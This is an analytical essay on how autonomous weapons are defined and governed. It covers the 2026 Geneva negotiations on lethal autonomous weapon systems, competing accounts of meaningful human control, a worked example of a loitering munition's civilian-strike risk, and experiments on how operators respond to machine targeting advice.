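# Is meaningful human control the best frame, or the only one, for governing autonomous weapons?

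## What are autonomous weapons, and where does the idea of meaningful human control come from?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify and select targets and use force against them without further human intervention. People build the weapon, choose the kinds of object it may attack and switch it on, but its sensors and software determine which particular object it strikes and when. Governments have debated rules for these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and diplomats there call them lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Most of the debate has centered on the demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

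The definition depends on what the weapon does after activation and requires no minimum level of intelligence. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view and finds versions of it at the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war. A purely mechanical device can meet the definition, as can weapons that armed forces have owned for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, missile interceptors and even landmines. A government can also define the category so narrowly that nothing falls into it. In its 2017 doctrine, the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop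 any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this wording, which the ministry has since softened, was politically motivated.

### Autonomous weapons already in service

Navies were early users of autonomous weapons. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship, when a sailor would be too slow to aim. The larger Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles at longer range. On land, Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that Aegis and Iron Dome had been in use for some time with little objection to their autonomy. One possible reason is that these systems guard a ship or a town against a known kind of threat rather than search for targets.

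A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles over an area searching for a target, then dives on it and explodes. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes the best-known example, the Israeli Harpy, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Harpy's crew can launch it towards an area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, detects radar emissions and compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives if a signal matches, but breaks off if the radar stops emitting. People judge beforehand that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set how close a match must be, but the munition finds the specific radar it will hit.

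In the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, software handles more of the targeting than in a weapon that homes in on a hostile radar's emissions. In one mode, the software learns what a type of target looks like before the strike and compares that with what the bomb's camera sees in flight. The image provides only shapes as proxies for the legally relevant facts, and the bomb must also track the object from detection to impact.

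Both weapons rely on a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon treats as a target. Sari regards selection as the core of the definition. Selection separates autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which propose targets for a human to approve, and from weapons that only deliver force to a target someone has already chosen. But the machine never selects targets entirely on its own, because people write the profile and set the threshold.

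### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers often describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the system waits before each attack until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attacks or can stop them.

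The US Department of Defense counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous. Its definition includes "operator-supervised" systems, which an operator can override but which need no further input to attack. A Phalanx gun firing automatically is therefore an autonomous weapon even if a sailor is ready to switch it off. American officials call a weapon "semi-autonomous" if a human has selected its targets. A 2026 US Senate bill, in the text on govinfo, would apply that term to weapons intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has already selected, even if the weapons find, track and identify potential targets by themselves.

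The idea of a person "in" or "on" the loop does not fit a fire-and-forget missile well. Its crew picks out one tank, launches the missile, and cannot intervene after that. Nobody is in or on the loop at the moment of impact, but the missile is not autonomous by the standard definition because a person chose the tank. The terms describe whether someone can still act at the moment of attack, not who picked the target or how much that person knew.

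### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs autonomous weapons as it does rifles and artillery. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

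Verification matters most for a weapon that picks its own targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. People can finish all four before launching a fire-and-forget missile, but before launching a Harpy they can finish only the legal classification, and only for hostile radars as a class, because there is no particular radar to check yet.

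### How Geneva decides, and what it agreed in 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from informal expert meetings in 2014 to 2016 to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which produced guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of a possible agreement while leaving open whether it would be binding.

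The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a text. On 3 September 2026, the day before the group's mandate ended, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reminded delegates that the report could include only what all 128 parties could accept. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, he had just deleted a paragraph. Some states refused the word "shall" in it because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties they already had. Switzerland and Austria called the remaining text a minimum, and Armenia regretted that it did not cover transfers of the weapons.

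The group adopted the report on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* covers a preparatory meeting the following week, where Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Russia welcomed the report but repeated in the same speech that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. States that want a treaty and states that don't can therefore both accept a consensus text. The report went to the CCW's review conference of November 2026 for endorsement.

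Paragraph 25 of the report contains the group's working characterisation of a LAWS, which Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under this characterisation, a LAWS is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", without needing "intervention by a human being operating the system".

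States have bargained over almost every phrase of the definition. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), required the components to form a "functionally integrated combination", a term the United States rejected. Sari thinks the replacement, "operating together", is looser. The old wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a whole network of sensors that changes from one attack to the next might count as part of an autonomous weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing.

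The reference to loss of life settled a long dispute over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks, describes an attempt in September 2025 to define the word as able to cause death, while still covering weapons that on a given occasion only wound people or destroy objects. A year later the United States and South Korea still wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force, and Ireland and Panama still opposed this. The compromise added loss of life to the opening sentence and kept subparagraph B, which concerns a system's effects.

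The phrase "is capable of" does more than any other to set the scope of the characterisation. Before the adoption, In den Bosch stated for the record that these words govern everything after them (United Nations transcript, 4 September). A system's purpose or main function makes no difference, and the group had considered and declined proposals framed in those terms. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category by describing it as built for use against equipment. Lundgren and Wood object that this covers far too much, since an interceptor that only ever aims at missiles is "capable of" killing if the debris lands on a town. They read the words correctly, but their objection has limited force because paragraph 25 by itself prohibits nothing. France made that argument at the opening meeting, saying that a characterisation should be broad and leave prohibitions and restrictions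 to later paragraphs (United Nations transcript, 31 August). The ICRC (2026) had likewise called the version then under discussion workable and urged states not to narrow it.

The sharpest dispute was over which systems to exclude. Subparagraph A's characterisation covers a system even if people have set its potential targets or their characteristics in advance, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or "specific group of targets", that it will engage. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Bangladesh asked for "group of specific targets" instead, so that the exclusion would apply only if a human had picked out every member of the group. It feared that the chair's wording would let a human name a group and leave the machine to find the members. Panama, Colombia and the ICRC sided with Bangladesh. Ireland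 called the whole exclusion a loophole, because an operator's knowledge of a target becomes more outdated the longer and farther a weapon travels. Turkey would accept changes to the paragraph only if the exclusion was kept in full.

The chair's wording survived, and In den Bosch tried to close the gap with a recorded understanding. Under it, a specific group is one that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the system finds the members, the system remains a LAWS. This answers most of Bangladesh's concern, provided that states follow the chair's oral statement when they read the text. It does not address Ireland's concern, because a formation identified at noon may have scattered among other traffic by two o'clock.

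### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In 2010, a meeting of experts in Berlin, convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned against losing human control over lethal force. In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, under which commanders and operators should be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a commentary on British military policy. It argued that people should have such control over each individual attack.

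Article 36 then wrote briefing papers for the diplomats who met in Geneva in November 2013 and May 2014. UNIDIR reports that many states at the May meeting welcomed the idea of meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, used the idea to argue for a ban, saying that autonomous weapons make such control difficult or impossible.

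UNIDIR's paper, written within months of that meeting, is the best early account of why the phrase caught on. A minister or a newspaper reader can understand it without knowing how a seeker works. Most governments are willing to say they want meaningful human control, and by 2014 Britain and the United States already had policies that called for human control or human judgment. Negotiators who use the phrase do not have to predict the technology, which would change faster than any treaty. The phrase also fits IHL, which assigns responsibility to people, and leaves room for moral objections that a purely legal or technical test would exclude. UNIDIR preferred it to "in the loop" because "meaningful" directs attention to the quality of human involvement. A person who presses a button every few seconds is in the loop, but it would be odd to call that control.

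The same paper set out the weaknesses. As the phrase spread, people dropped the words about individual attacks, and soon some meant control over the weapon, others over its critical functions, and others over the attack. Control could mean only that a human supervises or approves each attack, or it could also include design, testing, planning and limits on use, in which case a reliable weapon might need nobody watching. "Meaningful" could refer to having enough time to step in, or enough information to judge. UNIDIR also noted that autonomy is most useful to an army when the enemy is jamming its radio links, and that two equally advanced opponents may fight too fast for any operator to follow. The analyst Paul Scharre had pointed out that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one standard of control proposed at the May meeting.

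UNIDIR did not think the vagueness of "meaningful human control" made the term unusable. Treaties ban "unnecessary suffering" without defining it, and states still apply the rule. The comparison is limited, because armies had long experience of weapons and wounds to help them interpret that phrase, but in 2014 they had little comparable experience with machines that choose targets. UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control was a way to discuss the problem but did not resolve the technical, legal and moral questions. Drafters at the UN later preferred the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

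### Rival frames

UNIDIR called meaningful human control a framing, a term it took from the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. They use it for the deliberate effort of a group to build a shared understanding that moves people to act together. For rules on weapons, a frame is the question around which the rules are built. Human control asks who controls the weapon. In 2014 the competing proposals were to ask whether a weapon's compliance with IHL is predictable, or whether a human intended each death. UNIDIR judged that both fit inside human control. Five other frames ask questions that it does not obviously contain:

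- Legal review asks whether the state checked, before fielding the weapon, that its forces can use it lawfully.
- Rules graded by risk ask how much harm the weapon could do in a given use, and set stricter duties as the danger rises.
- Bans ask whether some autonomous weapons, such as those that target people, are unacceptable however people supervise them.
- Control of spread asks who can obtain the weapons, their parts and their software.
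- Measures against escalation ask whether the weapons could start or widen a war that nobody wanted.

### An example munition

Suppose an army's loitering munition spends two hours searching 100 square kilometres for one type of armoured vehicle. The area contains ten of these vehicles and 500 civilian vehicles. The munition recognises 95% of real targets and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets.

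At those error rates, a munition that examines every vehicle once will on average recognise 9.5 of the ten armoured vehicles (10 × 0.95) and mistake five civilian vehicles for targets (500 × 0.01). Five of the 14.5 matches, or about 34%, are therefore civilian. If the munition meets the vehicles in random order and dives on the first match, it has roughly a one in three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The risk is this high because there are so many civilian vehicles. With 50 instead of 500, and the same software, it falls to 5%.

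Under paragraph 25, the munition is a lethal autonomous weapon system because it can find, choose and strike a vehicle by itself, the strike can kill, and its crew has specified only a class of targets. If the crew had located one column of ten armoured vehicles and sent the munition after that column, the exclusion for a specific group would apply, even if civilian traffic had mixed with the column before the munition arrived. If an operator had to approve each match over a radio link, a person would arguably determine each specific target, so this use would also be excluded, although the munition could still attack by itself.

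## What is human control meant to secure, and what would a rule requiring it say?

Supporters of human control hope it will serve four purposes: ensuring that a person judges whether each attack is lawful, leaving someone responsible for the result, keeping the decision to kill with a moral agent, and giving people a chance to stop a weapon that malfunctions. Campaigners and diplomats often don't distinguish between these purposes, but anyone drafting a rule has to, because a requirement that serves one may do nothing for another.

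### Four purposes

The law's tests apply to particular attacks, and the results change with the facts. Shelling a bridge may be lawful while enemy tanks are crossing it and unlawful an hour later, when the tanks have gone and refugees fill the road. Proportionality is the hardest test because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, attributes the ability to make such comparisons to "prudential judgment", which means applying broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. The two groups think a weapon could hardly do this, however much data it processed. Another Human Rights Watch report extends the argument to the right to life, under which lethal force is a last resort. A police officer can notice small cues in someone's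 behaviour, or talk to the person and calm things down.

This argument is weak as a prediction about software, because a program may come to estimate civilian harm better than a tired officer with a map. But the case for human judgement does not depend on that prediction. The advantage of destroying a vehicle depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, and the law requires people to weigh that advantage. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS affirms that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A person therefore still has to decide whether the attack is justified, even if software estimates the harm.

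Responsibility is a separate matter. Criminal law mostly punishes people for harm they intended or knowingly risked. If a weapon hits a school bus because of a flaw nobody knew about, the commander, the operator and the programmer may all have acted in good faith. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A report of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe treats the weapon as a tool, so a person who uses it to commit a war crime is the criminal. That is right for deliberate crimes but doesn't help much with accidents. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Geneva group in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. "Only" is too strong, because a state can owe compensation for what its weapons do, no matter who controlled them. The claim is more convincing for individuals, since a commander who had to learn a weapon's error rate before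 launching it cannot plead ignorance afterwards.

The argument from moral agency would apply even to a weapon that never made mistakes. The Assembly's report says that machines have no feelings and are not moral agents, and that people should be morally as well as legally responsible for what the weapons do. On this view, a killing that nobody considered is wrong in some way even if it is lawful. An obvious objection is that artillery crews seldom know whom they will kill either. A defender can answer that the crew at least decides to shell a certain place at a certain time, whereas the crew of a searching weapon decides only that it may hit something matching a description. The difference is one of degree, and it is greatest for weapons that target people directly, which the ICRC wants to prohibit.

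Finally, a person can act as a fail-safe. Jamming, decoys, bad weather or a programming error can send a weapon at the wrong object, and since every copy runs the same software, one error can recur across hundreds of weapons. The Assembly's report adds that someone may have to intervene during an operation to make up for failings when the weapon was developed or activated. Of the four purposes, this one depends least on a human, because a timer that destroys the weapon after two hours also limits the damage.

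These purposes require control at different moments. A commander can accept responsibility before launch and have no further involvement, but a fail-safe has to work after launch. Legal judgement can come early only if the facts it relies on will still be true at impact. Human control is still attractive as a basis for rules because the same knowledge serves all of these purposes. Someone who understands the weapon, knows what is in the search area and can set limits can judge the attack, can fairly be held responsible for it, has made a real decision to kill and is more likely to notice when something has gone wrong.

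### Attempts to define control

In 2016 Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, wrote a briefing paper for the Geneva delegates entitled *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They started from two cases that they expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control of any kind. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates it, without understanding what is happening. They then listed the elements that control needs:

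- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

Roff and Moyes spread these elements over the periods before, during and after a war, so the list covers testing and training as well as the moment of attack. It is a good checklist and has influenced much later drafting, but it is weak as a rule because nearly every item contains an adjective without a threshold. For instance, it doesn't establish whether the example munition's 1% error rate is "reliable".

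The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, gave a more theoretical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Applied to machines, the theory gives two conditions for human control.

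Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts change so that those people would have reason to stop, the system should stop. Suppose the crew of an armoured vehicle surrenders and puts a white flag on the hatch. The commander no longer has a lawful reason to attack, but the vehicle's shape hasn't changed, so the example munition still dives at it. The munition fails to track a relevant reason to stop, and it would fail no matter who launched it.

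Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. Whether the munition meets this condition depends partly on how the army briefs its officers. An officer who hears that it recognises 95% of targets and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets may conclude that it is almost always right. To work out the real risk, the officer also needs to know how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

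This account explains why a person who approves targets without understanding them lacks control, and why a person far from the battlefield may have it. It does not require anyone to be watching at the moment of attack. But it would be hard to apply as law, because the reasons of the designer, the commander and the government may conflict, and the theory does not by itself determine whose should prevail. An outside inspector also could not easily check how many morally relevant facts a weapon responds to.

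Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, came closer to something an army could follow. In a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) gave up the search for a single standard. One strict enough for a weapon hunting in a city would also forbid a ship's anti-missile gun, for which milder control may be sufficient. One loose enough for the gun would permit too much in the city. They distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

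1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, without further human involvement.

If-then rules set the required level of human control according to the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it performs its task. In later work the two made the stricter levels the default, allowing milder ones only where states agree on an exception. The example munition attacks at level 5 among 500 civilian vehicles. It is hard to see what exception would cover it, so someone would probably have to choose or at least approve each target. A Phalanx gun defending a ship on the open sea could stay at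 level 4. No other proposal here separates these cases so clearly, but states would first have to negotiate each exception.

### The December 2025 draft

The UN drafters did not adopt levels. Box III of the December draft contains a general requirement followed by a list. The requirement is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of the weapons to comply with international law, in particular IHL. The list, which is not exhaustive, gives five measures that states "should" take:

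- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control. A human must assess the legal obligations, especially as regards the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and there must be due regard for ethical considerations.
- Make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
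- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

None of the draft's measures requires a person to approve an attack or watch it happen, so the draft follows the broad reading of control, in which people also exercise control through planning and limits on use. Of the four purposes, the draft gives most support to lawful judgement, through the human legal assessment and the limits on use. The rules on mission parameters and deactivation guard against malfunction. Only a few words, about ethical considerations, address moral agency. Elsewhere the draft repeats an old clause that leaves civilians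 and combatants protected by "the dictates of public conscience", but as a statement of general law, not as a duty on commanders.

A separate box covers responsibility. Under it, people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and states must ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command. States should also provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. These provisions make sense together, since an operator could not meet the tracing condition if the interface hid the weapon's error rate.

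The draft's wording limits its force. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the draft sets out positive duties to exercise control without making clear that a lack of control warrants a prohibition. With a prohibition, a state would break the rule by using a weapon that nobody adequately controls. Under the December wording, a state that skipped a measure would have failed to do something it "should" do, and an opponent would still have to show that the attack violated IHL. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) similarly criticizes the draft's measures for the rest of a weapon's life, including control across its life cycle. States were to take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations", which implied that they were optional.

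### What the September 2026 report kept and cut

The group's chair, In den Bosch, issued further versions on 5 June, 7 July and 3 September, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Some provisions disappeared early and others only on the last day. The table compares the December wording with the outcome.

| Provision | December 2025 | By adoption in September 2026 |
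|---|---|---|
| General requirement | Human judgement and control "is needed" | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |
| Law it serves | International law, in particular IHL | Narrowed to the law of armed conflict |
| Chain of command and human legal assessment | Included, with ethical considerations | Apparently kept, without ethical considerations |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and engagements | Included | Kept on 3 September, with no later cut reported |
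| No unsupervised change of mission parameters | Included | Still in the text hours before adoption |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Included | In the July draft, with no later cut reported |
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | Included | Deleted by July |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Absent | Restored by July, then deleted |
| Understanding of capabilities and effects | States ensure that people understand them | Weakened: people must be able to understand them |
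| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | References deleted |

Human Rights Watch gives the best account of the losses and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Its list of losses does not include the limits on use or the deactivation measure, so these probably survived in some form. On 3 September In den Bosch told delegates that he had split one measure in two because some of them thought its main point lay at the beginning, but had kept the rest as "an essential measure for many" (United Nations transcript). This was apparently the measure on anticipating effects and limiting use. Splitting it would explain why mission parameters, which came third in December, were in subparagraph 36(d) when Turkey mentioned them on 4 September (United Nations transcript).

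The change in word order may matter. In December "human" came before both nouns. In September Turkey referred to "control and human judgment", and In den Bosch used the same order when he presented the adopted report (United Nations transcript). Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged delegates to link "human" to both words, whereas the United States had refused the term "human control" in March (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Read literally, the new order lets a government argue that a software limit, such as a boundary the weapon will not cross, is the control, and that a human has to supply only the judgement. That reading is strained, because the chain of command puts people in charge of the weapon's use, but a government looking for latitude could try it.

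Removing ethical considerations took away the only measure that went beyond legal compliance. A rule based on the adopted text would do little to address the objection that, with autonomous weapons, no moral agent decides to kill. The adopted text also has a narrower legal scope. Human Rights Watch describes it as limited to IHL, while In den Bosch's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which arguably leaves room for human rights law during a war. On either description, the requirement does not cover police use of such weapons in peacetime.

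The words "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" were included in earlier drafts and later removed. A version before December had required the weapons' effects to be adequately so, and the July draft applied the terms to how the weapons operate and function. In September, Ukraine called the wording "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want a reliable weapon. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" (United Nations transcript). Britain pointed out that the terms have no distinct legal meaning, and that "traceable" generally means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output rather than being able to trace a weapon back to an accountable person. If so, removing that word did not remove the tracing condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind, because the text still contains the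 paragraphs on command and accountability, which serve that purpose.

Losing "reliable" and "predictable" did more harm, though paragraph 32 of the July draft partly compensates. It prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Turkey still counted it among the "must" provisions hours before adoption. No one can anticipate the effects of a wholly unpredictable weapon, so the prohibition implies some minimum of predictability, but it does not oblige a state to find out beforehand how often the weapon errs and in what conditions. The duty about understanding might have filled that gap, but In den Bosch softened it on 3 September, explaining that it is difficult to ensure that someone understands a thing. States now have to ensure only that it "can be understood".

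The deleted references to design and development matter because, on the broad reading, nobody has to watch the attack, and much of the control then lies with the engineers who write the target profile and the officials who test it. The last sentence of December's Box III required all its prohibitions and measures to shape design and development as well as use. The adopted report still addresses these people's work through legal reviews and other measures for various stages of a weapon's life, but it ties that work less closely to the requirement of control.

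Turkey also stated for the record that the references to control create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control. It listed six paragraphs phrased as "must" and said the list was incomplete. Paragraph 36 is not on the list, which is consistent with the control measures still being things that states "should" do.

### The measures applied to the example munition

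The December draft requires limits but does not specify how tight they must be. The example munition has every kind of limit in the draft. Its target type, flight time and search area are fixed, and it can strike only once because it destroys itself. Yet it has roughly a one in three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Even the deleted measure on military objects would not have stopped it, because its intended target is military.

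Searching a smaller area lowers the share of matches that are civilian only if the crew knows where the enemy is. Suppose the army cuts the search from 100 square kilometres to ten and civilian traffic is even across the area, so that the munition meets 50 civilian vehicles instead of 500. If all ten armoured vehicles are inside the smaller area, the munition will on average make 9.5 correct matches and 0.5 false ones, and the civilian share falls to 5%. If the crew chose the ten square kilometres blindly, it can expect only one armoured vehicle there, which gives 0.95 correct matches and 0.5 false ones, so about a third of matches are still civilian. An officer could report the same limit in both cases, and a superior could not tell from the limit alone which risk applied.

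Deactivation adds less human control than its name suggests. Because of the "and/or" in the December wording, a timer that destroys the munition after two hours is enough, even if there is no radio link and no one can call the munition back. The measure on mission parameters is also easy to meet, because the munition's software does not learn in flight and, on Turkey's reading, the munition may change its own route as long as it stays within the mission a human authorised.

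That leaves the human legal assessment and the prohibition on effects that people cannot anticipate. Both depend on the officer knowing how heavy the traffic is. The risk varies so much with the number of civilian vehicles that an officer without even a rough idea of that number cannot properly claim to anticipate the effects. Even with that knowledge, the officer would struggle to defend launching the munition into heavy traffic. IHL already requires every feasible precaution, and it may be feasible to wait for the road to clear or to approve the match over a radio link.

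The officer's calculation also assumes that the 1% error rate from testing will hold during the attack. If dust, or a local make of lorry that the testers never saw, raises it to 2%, the munition will make ten false matches and 9.5 correct ones, so just over half of its strikes will hit civilian vehicles. The July draft required the weapon to function reliably, which would have applied directly to this error. Under the adopted text, an officer has to rely on testing, the legal review and the more general duty to make the weapon's effects understandable.

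## Does a human in control prevent wrongful strikes?

The case for human control assumes that a person will notice when a weapon is about to hit the wrong target. Researchers have tested this by giving people, including soldiers, machine advice about targets and recording how they respond. Further evidence comes from several wrongful strikes in war in which people had the final say. Much of the evidence concerns decision-support systems, which do not count as autonomous weapons because a person approves each target. It is still relevant because the strictest versions of human control would require that approval.

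### What a reviewer adds

Suppose the army changes the example munition so that it cannot attack by itself. Whenever it finds a match, it sends a picture by radio to an operator, who approves or rejects the strike. The munition still flags, on average, 9.5 armoured vehicles and five civilian ones. The table shows how different operators would decide on those matches, based on assumed rejection rates.

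| Operator | False nominations rejected | Real targets rejected | Civilian vehicles approved | Real targets approved | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| Vigilant | 80% | 5% | 1 | 9.0 | 10% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1 | 5.7 | 15% |
| Deferential | 20% | 1% | 4 | 9.4 | 30% |

The last column is roughly the chance that the munition hits a civilian vehicle if it strikes the first match the operator approves. A vigilant operator cuts that chance from one in three to one in ten. A deferential operator hardly changes it, yet both operators would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every attack. The suspicious operator approves as few civilian vehicles as the vigilant one but also rejects 40% of the real targets. The army would probably send more munitions after those targets, which would put civilian traffic at risk again.

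If an operator rejects a fraction *f* of the false nominations and a fraction *t* of the true ones, the civilian share of approved strikes is:

5(1 − *f*) / [5(1 − *f*) + 9.5(1 − *t*)]

When *f* and *t* are equal, the share stays at 34% however many strikes the operator refuses. The operator can lower it only by rejecting false nominations at a higher rate than true ones, which requires seeing or knowing something the software missed. A blurred image of the same shape that the software misidentified would not help much.

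### Experiments with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In each of the ten, they gave a first answer, received advice and could then switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing, and whether the advice was right. Participants in a control condition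 received no advice.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but not enough to recognise its limits. Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

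Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. A result in the appendix is more relevant to wrongful strikes. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of those with little background in AI used the machine's advice accurately, and this share rose to nearly 70% as background increased. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to help people tell good advice from bad, although few of these participants were likely to resemble soldiers.

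In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested.

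Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in about 44% of trials and civilians in about 45%, and they conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. Those figures are probably too high, because the cadet count seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it (236 × 5 × 4/9). The results table lists 516. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as averse. The team acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

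Both experiments probably understate automation bias for another reason. Participants had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who approves nominations usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiments also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

An Israeli study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, described in Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), came closer to real targeting. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system,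 especially if they expected heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no automation bias, but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

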